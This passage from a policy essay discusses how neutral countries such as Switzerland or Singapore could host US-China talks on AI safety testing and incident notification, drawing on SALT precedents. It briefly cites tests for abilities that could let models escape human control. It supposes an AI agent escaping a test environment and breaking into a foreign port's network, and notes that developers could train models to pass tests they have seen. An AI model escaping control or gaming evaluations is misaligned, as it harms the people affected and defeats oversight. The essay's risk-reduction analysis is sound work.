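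Released models are much easier to study, so the comparison with seismology suits them better. Scientists anywhere can download an open model and test it without its maker's permission. Thorbecke describes a Shanghai laboratory's tests of five leading open models, which found early, measurable signs of abilities that could let a system escape human control. A laboratory in Switzerland or Singapore could repeat those tests. There is plenty to do, since developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 per cent of 857 model releases, according to an analysis that Thorbecke cites in discussing Chinese companies.

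But a neutral laboratory that tested only models anyone can download would expose Chinese models more than American ones, because the strongest American models are closed. In 2026 Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software. Beijing could reasonably object if the laboratory mostly published faults in Chinese products.

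The Group of Scientific Experts avoided a similar problem by comparing methods and leaving judgments about conduct to governments. American, Chinese and neutral laboratories could each run the same tests on the same open model and compare their results. This would fit the two powers' plan to share testing methods, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The United States and China have no suitable forum for the technical work because the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which government testing bodies formed in 2024, does not include China.

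The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives each a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also called for common methods of evaluating and verifying risks. A panel can compare published findings, but somebody still has to run the tests. Some tests cannot be fully public. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous information, and developers could train a model to pass a test they had seen.

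Of the six features, independent expertise currently has the best prospects, provided that it begins with testing methods and open models.

### Private companies

The American and Soviet governments owned the weapons they discussed, but private companies build most of the leading AI systems and may know about an incident well before any official does. Company leaders also disagree about what governments should do. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In September, Trump and several executives reached an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation. American diplomats could therefore make promises abroad that no law at home requires companies to keep.

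Governments can control these companies when they choose to. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew its new public model, Claude Fable 5, until the government lifted the restriction on it. Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. A state that can stop a company from releasing a model can also require the company to submit a report, which answers part of the objection.

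An incident channel between governments would work only if companies reported incidents to their own governments quickly. Suppose two governments promise to warn each other within 24 hours of learning about an incident, but a company takes 72 hours to tell its own government. The other country may then wait four days for a warning that fully complies with the agreement. Diplomats cannot fix this by negotiating with each other, but company engineers could tell them how quickly a developer can recognise an incident, which is a good reason to include some as advisers.

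### Hosts that depend on American or Chinese technology

Almost every possible host buys its chips and cloud services from American or Chinese companies. The American restrictions of November 2026 also cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. A country that earns money from such data centres has a strong reason not to annoy Washington, and one that relies on Chinese equipment or trade may be just as careful with Beijing. At the summit in Barbados where Guterres spoke, participants proposed regional pools of chips for countries that have few. These pools would widen access but would still depend on whoever supplies the chips.

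A host's dependence on one side is tolerable for a meeting. Finland depended on Soviet oil when it hosted the opening of SALT, but the Americans knew this, and each delegation worked in its own embassy. American and Chinese delegations at AI talks could likewise bring their own computers and keep their notes off the host's networks.

Dependence matters much more if the host tests models or stores records of training. Crypto AG's customers trusted Swiss machines they could not check, and a Swiss laboratory that relied on American chips could put Chinese officials in the same position. One safeguard would be to run each test once on American equipment and once on Chinese equipment, after both sides had examined both sets, and investigate any difference in the results.

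Several countries could be candidates:

- **Switzerland** hosted the 2024 dialogue, and most governments already have diplomatic missions in Geneva.
- **Austria** has international inspectors in Vienna and decades of experience with immunities for their staff, although it must follow European Union sanctions.
- **Singapore** hosted the 2018 summit between Trump and Kim Jong Un and has close ties to both powers, but its data centres are exposed to American chip rules.
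- **Malaysia** hosted American and Chinese trade negotiators in 2025 and has a similar problem with its data centres.
- **Malta** was acceptable to both Russia and the West as chair of the OSCE, but has fewer AI specialists to offer.
- **Barbados** has shown that it can convene a summit on AI safety, though long technical talks would require more secure offices and specialised staff.

### An example: talks on incident notification

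An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision. If one escaped from an American company's test environment and broke into a Chinese port's network, Chinese officials would see only an intrusion from American addresses. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University has warned that either side could easily mistake such incidents for deliberate escalation. Prompt notice of the escape might persuade the Chinese government to wait before retaliating.

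The two governments have agreed to set up a channel for such a warning but have not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If each sent a dozen specialists to Geneva for two weeks to settle these questions, they would have a precedent in the SALT working groups, which prepared the 1971 US-Soviet agreement to notify each other of nuclear accidents.

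The specialists would first have to define an incident. They might require a warning whenever an AI system is acting outside its developer's control and has reached, or could soon reach, computers in the other country. The warning would give the time, the networks affected, whether the system had stopped, and a phone number for an official who could answer technical questions. It would not include the model. The specialists would find it harder to decide whether a government must disclose the software weakness its system had exploited, since the victim would need that information to repair the damage but could also use it in an attack.

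They would also have to consider deception. A government could attack deliberately and then report an accident, so a warning alone would not prove that an intrusion was accidental. Chinese officials would check whether the intrusion ended when the Americans said it had, and whether the Americans helped with repairs. A government might also stay silent to avoid embarrassment or to hide what its systems can do. Regular practice could make silence less likely, because officials would already know whom to call. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends making a habit of talking before an emergency.

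The Swiss would have a limited part in all this.

| Need | What the host would supply | What the host would not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting place | A building for joint sessions | Rooms for confidential discussions, which each side would hold in its own mission |
| Entry | Visas and immunity for all delegates, including company engineers | Any say in whom the two governments send |
| Security | Police protection | Protection from spying; each side would bring its own computers and codes |
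| Press | A press room and a short agreed bulletin | Briefings on the talks |
| Text | Interpreters and, if both sides asked, a glossary in English and Chinese | The definition of an incident or the deadline for a warning |
| Practice | If both sides asked, scientists to write exercises about invented incidents | Information about real incidents |
| Incident channel | Nothing | Staff, equipment or a relay, since the line would run directly between the capitals |

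The host could also help before the delegates arrived. In 2024 the Americans sent technical experts to Geneva while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and MacCarthy and Schonander think this mismatch let the discussion drift into politics and trade. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the meeting largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk. Swiss diplomats could ask each government for its list of delegates a month ahead and tell both if the delegations did not match. This would be good offices in the narrow sense, since the Swiss would not propose anything about AI.

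Experts could first test the definitions in unofficial meetings. In another paper, the Center for International Security and Strategy recommends such meetings, known as Track Two dialogue, to build agreement among specialists that can later support official talks. Neither government would be embarrassed if a draft failed at this stage. A successful draft could go to the official teams in Geneva and then to the two leaders, who could approve it in Washington or Beijing, much as Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow what their delegations had written in Helsinki.
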